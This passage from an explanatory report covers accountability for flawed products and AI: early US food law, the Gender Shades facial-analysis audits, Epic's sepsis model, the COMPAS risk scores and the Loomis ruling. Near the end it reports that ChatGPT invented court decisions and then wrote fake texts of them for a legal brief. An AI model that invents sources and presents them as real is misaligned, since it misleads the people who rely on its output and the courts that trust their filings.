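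The states had already passed many pure food laws. In *The Origins of State Pure Food Regulation*, Law (2003) used state data on food prices and consumption to test whether traditional producers had wanted these laws to keep out new substitutes. He found that the evidence better fitted the explanation that buyers could not judge what they were getting. Makers of unadulterated food also supported the laws, as one would expect if accurate labels helped them sell it. But only about half the state laws assigned enforcement to a particular agency, and the other states did little or no enforcement. States also could not control how firms elsewhere made their food. Large wholesalers wanted a federal law partly to avoid dealing with different rules in every state.

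### What the 1906 Acts could enforce

The Meat Inspection Act was the stronger of the two. Federal inspectors examined animals before and after slaughter, enforced sanitary standards in the plants, and supervised meat processing. Packers needed their approval to sell across state lines.

Under the Pure Food and Drug Act, officials usually had to find a bad product on the market and take the case to court. *The Pure Food Bill* (1906), a medical journal's summary, gives the maximum fine as $200 for a first offence of shipping adulterated or misbranded goods between states. Later offences could bring a $300 fine, a year in prison, or both. These fines were small for a national manufacturer, but the government could also seize the goods and had to publish every conviction. Officials were now naming offenders publicly, as *The Lancet* had in the 1850s, but with a court judgment to support each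 case.

The Act required medicine makers to list ingredients such as alcohol and morphine on their labels, and this had some effect. Sales of patent medicines containing opiates fell by an estimated third. Buyers may have avoided these products once they could read what was in them, or makers may have removed the opiates.

False claims that a medicine could cure disease were much harder to stop. The Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the Act did not cover them. Congress amended the Act the next year to cover them, but, as Law explains in an overview of food and drug regulation, prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to defraud. A similar requirement had made Britain's 1860 Act hard to use. The industry that *Collier's* had exposed largely escaped control until 1938.

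The Act adopted the standards for drugs in two professional reference books, but there was no equivalent for food. Under the Act, a food was adulterated if an added substance lowered its quality, but the Act didn't say what the food should contain, so officials had to work this out product by product. According to *Adulterated and Misbranded Foods*, an article in an early medical journal, canners could add sugar to sweet corn and importers could bring in vegetables greened with copper, but only if the labels said so. The Bureau of Chemistry could publish its opinion of what jam ought to contain, but a manufacturer who disagreed could contest it in court. In Britain, by contrast, dairymen had faced a legal limit for milk since 1901.

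The bureau was small, so it often helped firms instead of prosecuting them. It gave technical advice and certified the quality of some products. Law and Libecap find that many foods improved as a result, but that enforcement worked only where the industry also stood to gain. In 1934, for example, Congress let shrimp packers on the Gulf coast put a notice of government supervision on their labels. Like the meat exporters, such producers wanted an official stamp, which was of no use to sellers of fake cures.

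Gordon Bettencourt (2022), in *Bread and Butter Policy*, blames low fines, loopholes and too few inspectors for the return of widespread deception. One loophole protected foods sold under a distinctive name. A company could sell a red, fruit-flavoured paste containing no strawberries as "Bred-Spred", provided it did not call it jam. In 1933 the Food and Drug Administration, the bureau's successor, put products like this in a travelling exhibition called the "Chamber of Horrors", but Congress still did not replace the Act. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. A new law in 1938 required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. It also let the agency set legal standards for what foods sold under their ordinary names had to contain.

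## The Gender Shades audit of facial analysis software

In February 2018, "Gender Shades" named three companies whose facial analysis software made far more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with light-skinned men. Six months later, one of its two researchers and a new colleague retested those products and tested two that the first study had left out. The second test gives some idea of what effect naming the companies had.

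### Three programs and 1,270 faces

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman, unlike face recognition, which tries to identify the person. They chose programs from IBM and Microsoft, which had large market shares, and from the Chinese company Megvii, whose product was called Face++. Other businesses sent photographs to these online services and built the answers into their own apps. The audit therefore measured what the developers sold, not what any particular deployer did with it.

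Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly light-skinned people, 80% in one and 86% in another, so a program could do badly on dark skin and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru made a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the lower three points as lighter (54% of the people) and the upper three as darker (46%). They ran the photographs through the programs in April and May 2017.

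| Faces given the wrong sex, 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Two of the programs were not much better for darker-skinned women than a coin toss, which would be wrong 50% of the time. This was not visible in the overall figures. Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people in the set but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the program.

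Some of the African portraits were lower in quality than the European ones, which might have explained the difference. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African portraits, which were about as sharp as the European ones and showed people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 24% of the darker-skinned South African women and none of the other South Africans.

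### Seven weeks' notice

The researchers followed a practice from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw usually tells the company first, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes anyway. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies a version of the paper that did not name any of them. *The New York Times* reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018.

IBM released a new version 66 days after the December notice, and Buolamwini presented its improved results alongside the original ones at a conference that month. Microsoft and Face++ took about 190 days. No law required them to act, and no regulator could fine them. But they had reason to worry about one another, because a company that left its program alone would look worse once its rivals improved theirs.

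The audit was largely but not fully independent, because by the time the paper came out, Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, part of the company whose software had the lowest error rates. This matters less than if Microsoft had supplied the data, because the researchers used services that anyone could buy and described their method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

### The same faces again

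*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) came closer to a controlled comparison than *The Lancet*, which had gone back to 34 London coffee shops but had no similar shops to compare them with. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions of the three named companies' software on the same portraits, and added software from Amazon and from Kairos, a small face recognition company.

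| Darker-skinned women given the wrong sex | 2017 | August 2018 | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 19.3 |
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 30.4 |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 17.7 |
| Kairos (not named) | No test | 22.5% | Unknown |
| Amazon (not named) | No test | 31.4% | Unknown |

All three named companies improved substantially without becoming less accurate for other groups. Microsoft's overall error rate fell to about 0.5%, Face++'s to 1.6% and IBM's to 4.4%, compared with 6.6% for Kairos and 8.7% for Amazon.

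IBM had reported a much lower error rate for darker-skinned women, 3.5%, on its own version of the test, and without the second outside test the public would have had only that figure. IBM had counted only answers to which the program gave a confidence score above 99%. Suppose a program gets 17 women in 100 wrong, and 14 of those mistakes are among the 20 answers with the lowest scores. Leaving out those 20 answers reduces the error rate to 3 in 80, or less than 4%, although the program hasn't changed. IBM's choice would be defensible if its customers also ignored low-scoring answers, but Buolamwini and Gebru had found that confidence scores were lowest for darker-skinned women.

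Amazon and Kairos were the unnamed comparison firms, but nobody had tested them on these faces in 2017. If Amazon's error rate began at about 35%, like those of IBM and Face++, it fell by only three or four points, while IBM's fell by 18 and Face++'s by 30. If it began at 50%, no better than chance, Amazon improved slightly more than IBM even though Amazon had not been named. The first assumption seems much more plausible, but the estimated size of the effect of being named depends on which starting rate is assumed.

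Five companies is also a very small sample. If naming had made no difference and the researchers had picked the three names at random, those three would still have ranked as the best three about one time in ten. But the researchers chose companies with a large market presence for the first test, and added Amazon to the second after learning that it sold face recognition to the police. Kairos was also an imperfect comparison, because its chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit and the company may already have been working on the problem.

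The companies might also have improved their programs more for the audit's portraits than for ordinary use. Raji and Buolamwini knew of this risk and had not given the portraits to any company before August 2018. But the published paper listed the countries and described the method, so a company could have assembled almost the same set from parliamentary websites. A program tuned to formal portraits of politicians might do less well with a badly lit snapshot. Testing the programs on a different balanced set of faces would have shown whether this had happened.

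IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, which is more direct evidence that it was a cause. Together with the size and speed of the improvements, this makes a good case that naming the companies led them to fix their software, though the data cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the naming.

To train and test its programs on more varied faces, IBM assembled a million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The people in them had not agreed to help develop face recognition. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019) presents the collection as a result of IBM's contact with Buolamwini.

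### Amazon disputes the result

The second study named Amazon, which responded very differently from the first three companies. The day after the results appeared in January 2019, Matt Wood, an executive at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing arm, called them misleading in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

Wood's best point was that guessing someone's sex and matching a face to a name are separate functions of Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, and use different technology. Police use the matching function, so a 31% error rate in guessing sex does not mean police get 31% of identifications wrong. Buolamwini replied that any system that analyses faces needs checking for bias. That is reasonable, but it leaves the matching function's error rate unmeasured.

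Wood also said that the researchers had used an old version, which Amazon had greatly improved in November 2018. Amazon tested the new version on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnicities. If Wood was right, Amazon had improved its product before the study named it, although civil liberties groups were already criticising it in public. But Wood gave no error rate for darker-skinned women, so his figures cannot fill the gap in the comparison.

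Finally, he complained that the study had not disclosed its confidence threshold, and said that police should use only matches with a score of at least 99%. At least one police customer did not follow this advice. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* quotes a spokesperson for the Washington County Sheriff's Office as saying, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold". A developer can recommend careful use, but the error rate a suspect faces depends on how the deployer sets up the software.

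Metz and Singer reported in *AI experts question Amazon’s facial-recognition technology* that in April at least 25 prominent AI researchers signed a letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police. Amazon continued those sales for another 14 months.

### Three companies leave the police market

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, by kneeling on his neck. Within three weeks, during nationwide protests, three of the five audited companies had announced limits on their face recognition business.

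- IBM said on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software, according to Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*. It would continue to support existing clients.
- Amazon stopped police use of Rekognition for a year from 10 June. In Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, it hoped this would give Congress time to pass suitable rules.
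- Microsoft promised on 11 June not to sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law. It had little to lose, because it did not supply any at the time, as Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020) reported.

The audits were at most a partial cause. More than two years had passed since the first audit, and the protests explain the timing much better. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had also campaigned against Amazon's sales to police for two years. But the audits gave campaigners evidence that shareholders, civil rights groups and members of Congress cited in letters to companies and regulators.

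These decisions had little to do with whether the companies had fixed the error. Microsoft had almost eliminated it, at least on the test portraits, and still stayed out of the police market. IBM withdrew a program that it had partly fixed. An audit can show that a program works badly for some people, but it can't determine who should be allowed to use an accurate one. An accurate program may even be more worrying for some users to have, because it is better at tracking people through a crowd. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, had asked Congress to halt police adoption until there were proper rules, citing mass surveillance as well as errors.

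Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021, but the pause is narrower than it first appeared. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* used archived copies of the company's terms to show that they limited the pause to "criminal investigations" about two weeks after the announcement. In 2024 the US Department of Justice disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition. Amazon replied that the pause covered only police departments' use of face comparison, and that nothing in the disclosure showed a breach. The disclosure did not mention face recognition, and the FBI would not say whether it used that function.

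The pause was still in the AWS terms of May 2026, with an exception for finding missing people. Other law enforcement agencies may use face comparison in criminal investigations if they train their staff, disclose the use publicly and have a person make any decision that affects someone's liberty. Amazon set these conditions and can change them, though they are stricter than those most deployers faced in 2019.

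### NIST tests the whole market

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, measured the accuracy of face recognition, which the two audits had not. In December 2019 it published results for 189 programs from a majority of the industry, and reported that most performed differently for different demographic groups.

A program can fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false negative) or wrongly match photographs of two different people (a false positive). NIST's full report found much larger differences between groups for false positives. When programs compared one photograph with another, false positives were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the program.

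Such differences matter most when police search a large database. Suppose a program wrongly matches strangers once in a million comparisons for one group and ten times as often for another. If every comparison carries the same risk, a search through a million photographs will return about one false match for a suspect from the first group and ten for a suspect from the second. In NIST's searches of 1.6 million police photographs, African American women had higher rates of false positives, but not with every program. Price (2019) reports in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* that the fairest programs were also among the most accurate.

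The companies that sell the technology stressed this last finding. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites six suppliers whose search programs showed no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups. The association has an obvious interest in promoting this result, but it does show that suppliers can avoid large differences. That doesn't help people whose local police bought a different program.

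NIST still runs tests at public expense and names the developers. Its *FRTE Demographics* lists error rates by age, sex and race in a table last updated in March 2025. Accuracy has improved greatly since 2018, so the Gender Shades figures no longer describe current products. However, Grother, a NIST scientist, warns in his slides of the risk from old programs still in use. A police department that runs its own copy of a program keeps the old errors until it installs a new version.

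### Wrongful arrests and the rules for police

By May 2021 face recognition had contributed to the false arrest of several Black men, according to the ACLU of Washington (2021). One was Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches after a search wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shop's security video. The software came from DataWorks Plus, which neither audit had tested, so better programs from Microsoft or IBM could not have helped him.

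Williams sued, and in 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and changed its rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a face recognition result alone. They also may not show a witness a line-up based only on such a result, because a program that searches for similar faces tends to find innocent people who look like the culprit. A lawsuit over one man's arrest thus changed what a deployer does, whatever software it buys.

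Many of the early American laws restricted the use of face recognition instead of setting accuracy standards. San Francisco banned its use by city agencies in 2019, and Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed similar bans. Two states came closer to requiring the kind of repair that companies had made voluntarily in response to Gender Shades. A 2020 Washington State law requires companies that supply public agencies to allow independent tests. If a test finds materially unfair differences between groups, the company has 90 days to produce and carry out a plan to reduce them. The law does not specify how large a difference must be to trigger this requirement.

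A 2022 Virginia law lets police use only facial recognition programs that have found the right person at least 98% of the time in a relevant NIST test, with "minimal" variation by race, skin tone, ethnicity or sex. The 98% measures how often a program finds someone who is in the database. The danger to an innocent person is a false positive, often when the culprit is not in the database, and the law's only safeguard against that is the undefined word "minimal". A witness before the House Oversight Committee had warned that narrow standards could become "checkbox certification", which lets a company call its product safe without considering how customers will use it.

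The European Union has gone further with live face recognition, and since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using it in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. A company that breaks one of the Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether police forces and other public authorities can be fined.

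## Epic's sepsis warning model in hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the body's organs begin to fail, and about one in three people who die in an American hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are easy to miss. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose patient-record software serves more than half of US hospitals, released a program to warn staff when patients were developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Each hospital decided how to set up the program and when to replace it, whereas the online facial analysis services changed for every customer at once.

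### A risk score every 15 minutes

The Epic Sepsis Model calculated a risk score between 0 and 100 from a patient's record and updated it every 15 minutes. Each hospital chose the threshold score at which the software alerted nurses or doctors, who then decided whether to examine the patient, order tests or start antibiotics. A lower threshold would catch more cases but raise more false alarms.

Epic built and tested the model on records of more than 400,000 patient visits to three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company told TechTarget that customers could see the full formula and its accuracy figures, but these came from Epic itself, and outsiders could not access the customer website. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*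 points out that Epic did not have to submit the tool to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that no formal system tracked how well it worked across hospitals.

A hospital with the staff to do so could test the model on its own patients, but it also had reasons not to wait. Medical guidelines strongly recommend screening patients for sepsis, and federal agencies judge hospitals partly on their sepsis rates.

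### The test at Michigan Medicine

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or about 7%. With the threshold set at 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays. It caught 843 cases of sepsis and missed 1,709.

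| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 33%. It flagged 6,971 patients, but only 12% of them had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. This was better than guessing, since the same number of patients picked at random would have included about 463 with sepsis. But the absence of an alert was not very reassuring, because patients without one still had a 5.4% chance of sepsis, compared with 6.6% for all patients.

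An alert is also less useful if doctors are already treating the patient. Of the 843 patients with sepsis the model caught, 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or one such patient for every 38 alerts.

These figures depend on the threshold, so researchers also use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

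Most of the disagreement came from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated the start of the illness from when a clinician intervened. A model can do well on such a test by picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong on its own terms. The chemists who tested milk sample No. 53 had disagreed for much the same reason. The Michigan definition was more useful to hospitals, though, because a warning has little value once treatment has begun.

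Later research by another Michigan team supported this criticism. The model was right 62% of the time when the team used only data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). It was right 53% of the time, hardly better than chance, when the team used only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test for infection.

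The model's performance varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with results from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which matches Epic's best figure. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that a study of nine hospitals suggested the model might work best where patients were less seriously ill.

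*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the sepsis model and arrived at a score of 0.65. For Epic's model of unplanned readmissions, it found a much smaller gap between outside tests (0.70) and Epic's own (0.73), possibly because it is much easier to establish whether a patient came back to hospital than when sepsis began.

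### Epic's reply and the new version

Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the study lacked "the required validation, analysis, and tuning that organizations need to do before deployment". It also told TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, and that the study's threshold had produced too many false alarms.

The point about the 183 patients was fair, because sepsis is deadly enough to justify many unnecessary checks. The argument about the threshold was weaker. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed at least as many cases of sepsis, and the AUROC would still have been 0.63. Epic's point about tuning made the buyer responsible for finding out whether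 the product worked.

Epic then released a new version in 2022. It adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on infection and organ failure. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes documents that advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. Epic said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that it had begun the redesign in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out. If so, publication did not start the redesign, though it may have influenced or hastened it. The new definition addressed one of the researchers' main criticisms, but the evidence that exposure caused the repair is weaker than it was for IBM and Microsoft after the Gender Shades audit.

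There is stronger evidence that the new version is better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version sent the alerts while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare them on the same patients. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. With thresholds set so that each version caught 60% of the sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

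| New version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Most alerts were still false. At Michigan, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis was almost the same as in 2021, although the model now caught 60% of cases instead of 33%. This comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

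The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a patient's blood count is not yet available, so the researchers excluded anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. If these patients count as missed, the new version caught about 42% of Michigan's cases. But no program could have given doctors much warning about patients who were already ill when they arrived.

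The test may also have favoured the new version. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which the researchers used to identify sepsis, and only the new version was sending alerts. But recorded sepsis rates did not change much after the hospitals installed it, so this effect was probably small. All four health systems had tuned the new version to their own patients, so the results do not show how well it works without tuning. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

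### Switching it off, keeping it or testing it

Some hospitals turned the original model off, and doctors elsewhere learned to ignore its alerts, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. It is unclear how common either response was. In August 2025 Epic said that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. So about three years after Epic released the better model, at least half of these customers had not installed it.

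Even Michigan Medicine kept using the old version for more than three years after its own researchers had shown how poorly it worked there. Wong and colleagues report that all four health systems relied on the old version for live alerts before they changed to the new one, which Michigan did around November 2024. The four systems depended on sepsis alerts for patient care and did not think they could switch them off, even to test both versions silently.

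Keeping the old model was not necessarily careless. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had published evidence that the model helped their patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). An alert's usefulness also depends on how staff respond, so a mediocre alert that a nurse checks quickly may help more than a good one that doctors ignore.

Hospitals that test the model locally because nobody else has checked it are being cautious buyers. But some local testing would be necessary even if the developer supplied a better model and published honest results, because no single threshold suits every hospital. Emory needed a threshold of 37 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, while Michigan needed 14. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more patients.

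Health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them first, according to Wong and colleagues, who cite a 2025 survey of US hospitals by Nong and colleagues. Testing requires people who can extract and analyse patient records, so it is probably harder for a small rural hospital than for a university medical centre. It is still possible for a hospital that serves poorer patients, since MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, took part in the 2026 study. The health sector has asked the US Department of Health and Human Services to help evaluate AI tools, according to Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*.

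### A duty to inform hospitals, and its removal

In 2021 Singh called for more regulation of clinical software. At the end of 2023, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a federal certification program for health-record software, issued a rule that partly addressed the problem. From January 2025, developers of certified software had to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool they supplied with it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, explains that these included who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and what its known risks were. Developers also had to manage those risks.

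Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so the rule covered most of the market. It set an enforceable standard for disclosure but not for accuracy. A sepsis model with an AUROC of 0.63 could comply if the developer supplied the required information, and the hospital would still have to decide whether that was good enough.

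The requirement will last less than two years. ONC finalised its removal in October 2026, with effect from 28 December. Developers will also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification or keep this information up to date, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). ONC's earlier proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have dropped 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. ONC dropped only 14, but it still removed the AI requirements, even though most of the public comments on that change opposed it.

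ONC argued that clinicians rarely looked at the information while treating patients and that compliance discouraged investment. It was probably right about clinicians, but as some commenters replied, the people who needed the information were the committees that choose and monitor a hospital's software. ONC also expects lighter rules to attract more competitors and give hospitals more choice (2026), though more choice is less useful to buyers who can't tell a good model from a bad one.

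Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals ask for the same 31 items in their purchase contracts. A large hospital system may well get them, but a small one has less bargaining power, as did the small milk shops that wanted warranties from their suppliers.

A powerful customer can put pressure on its AI suppliers. Medicare, the federal health insurance program, is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance, and in the first three months it sent compliance demands to four of its six suppliers. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, but the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. These results became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

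ONC also said that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. But many of the tools built into patient records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, as Epic's original sepsis model did in practice. The FDA does review some competing products, and in 2026 it cleared a sepsis warning device from Bayesian Health, so hospitals can buy both reviewed and unreviewed sepsis tools.

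Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that some health care provider groups are asking the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI. The groups argue that these companies are best placed to evaluate the tools they make.

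## Courts and AI errors: who has to answer

Courts have held different people responsible for AI errors, but none of the following decisions ordered anyone to repair the AI. Wisconsin's highest court let judges keep using a disputed risk score if they received written warnings about it. Judges in several countries have penalised lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented, and a Canadian tribunal made an airline pay for its chatbot's wrong advice.

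### A risk score with five warnings

COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe, uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of its scores for about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk, while white defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated low risk.

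Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants. The analysis and Northpointe's argument could both be right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Rated high risk | 75 | 25 |
| Of these, reoffend | 45 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 25 | 75 |
| Of these, reoffend | 5 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
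| Did not reoffend but had a high rating | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

The score passes Northpointe's test because a high rating means a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups, but it fails ProPublica's because people in Group A who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high as those in the other group. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that sometimes errs generally cannot pass both tests. The recorded rates also depend on whom the police arrest. Northpointe could not simply repair this fault, because people disagreed about what makes a score fair.

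Less than two months after ProPublica published its analysis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited it in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges. Northpointe's COMPAS software rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision. Loomis appealed, partly because Northpointe kept its formula secret, so he could not check whether his score was accurate.

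The court upheld the sentence and let judges go on using COMPAS, within limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Any report to a judge that includes a score must give these limits and five warnings:

- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors.
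- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk people.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has yet checked the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the prison and probation service, not for sentencing.

The court reasoned that Loomis could check his own answers and his public criminal record. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the court did not address his inability to see how much each answer counted. The judges knew little about the weighting either. Northpointe had asked to submit a brief explaining the tool, but the majority refused. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get" and thought it was a mistake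 to refuse the brief.

### Did the warnings change sentences?

No published study appears to have measured whether the warnings changed sentencing in Wisconsin. ProPublica reported after the ruling that the effect was unclear. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, told ProPublica that a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely, regardless of the instructions.

The warnings are also hard to apply. Suppose a judge sees a score of 8 for a black defendant and reads that some studies have raised questions about race. She does not know whether to treat the 8 as a 7, a 5 or still an 8. A law review comment quoted in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) objected that judges cannot know "how much to discount these assessments".

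*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) finds a deeper conflict in the ruling. The court approved the use of COMPAS in Loomis's case partly because the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without it, but a score can improve a sentence only if it affects the judge's decision.

Risk scores can affect sentences. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and theft convictions in Virginia. The study found that a risk tool's recommendations markedly reduced jail time for low-risk offenders, although judges still appeared to treat black offenders more harshly. Elsewhere the effects have been small and tended to fade, according to research cited in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of Pennsylvania judges who resisted a different risk tool. So even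 if Wisconsin's judges now give COMPAS little weight, the warnings may not be the reason.

A better test would compare sentences for defendants just above and just below the line between two risk categories. *Ghosting the Machine* cites evidence from another state that sentences differed sharply across such a line. If the gap in Wisconsin narrowed after July 2016, the warnings would be a likely cause.

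The ruling did not hurt the developer much. The company, now called equivant, presents *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* as a victory on its website, with the subtitle "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing".

### Cases that never existed

In 2023 two New York lawyers representing a client against the airline Avianca filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies, the lawyers supplied texts that ChatGPT had also written. On 22 June, Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered the lawyers to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Charlotin notes in the public database *AI Hallucination Cases* that Castel punished them mainly for standing by the cases after others had questioned them.

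*Mata v. Avianca* was widely publicized, but the number of recorded cases involving false material from AI kept growing. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started a database of these cases in April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material.

| Date | Cases in the database | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 149 | eDiscovery Today |
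| December 2025 | 690 | eDiscovery Today |
| May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

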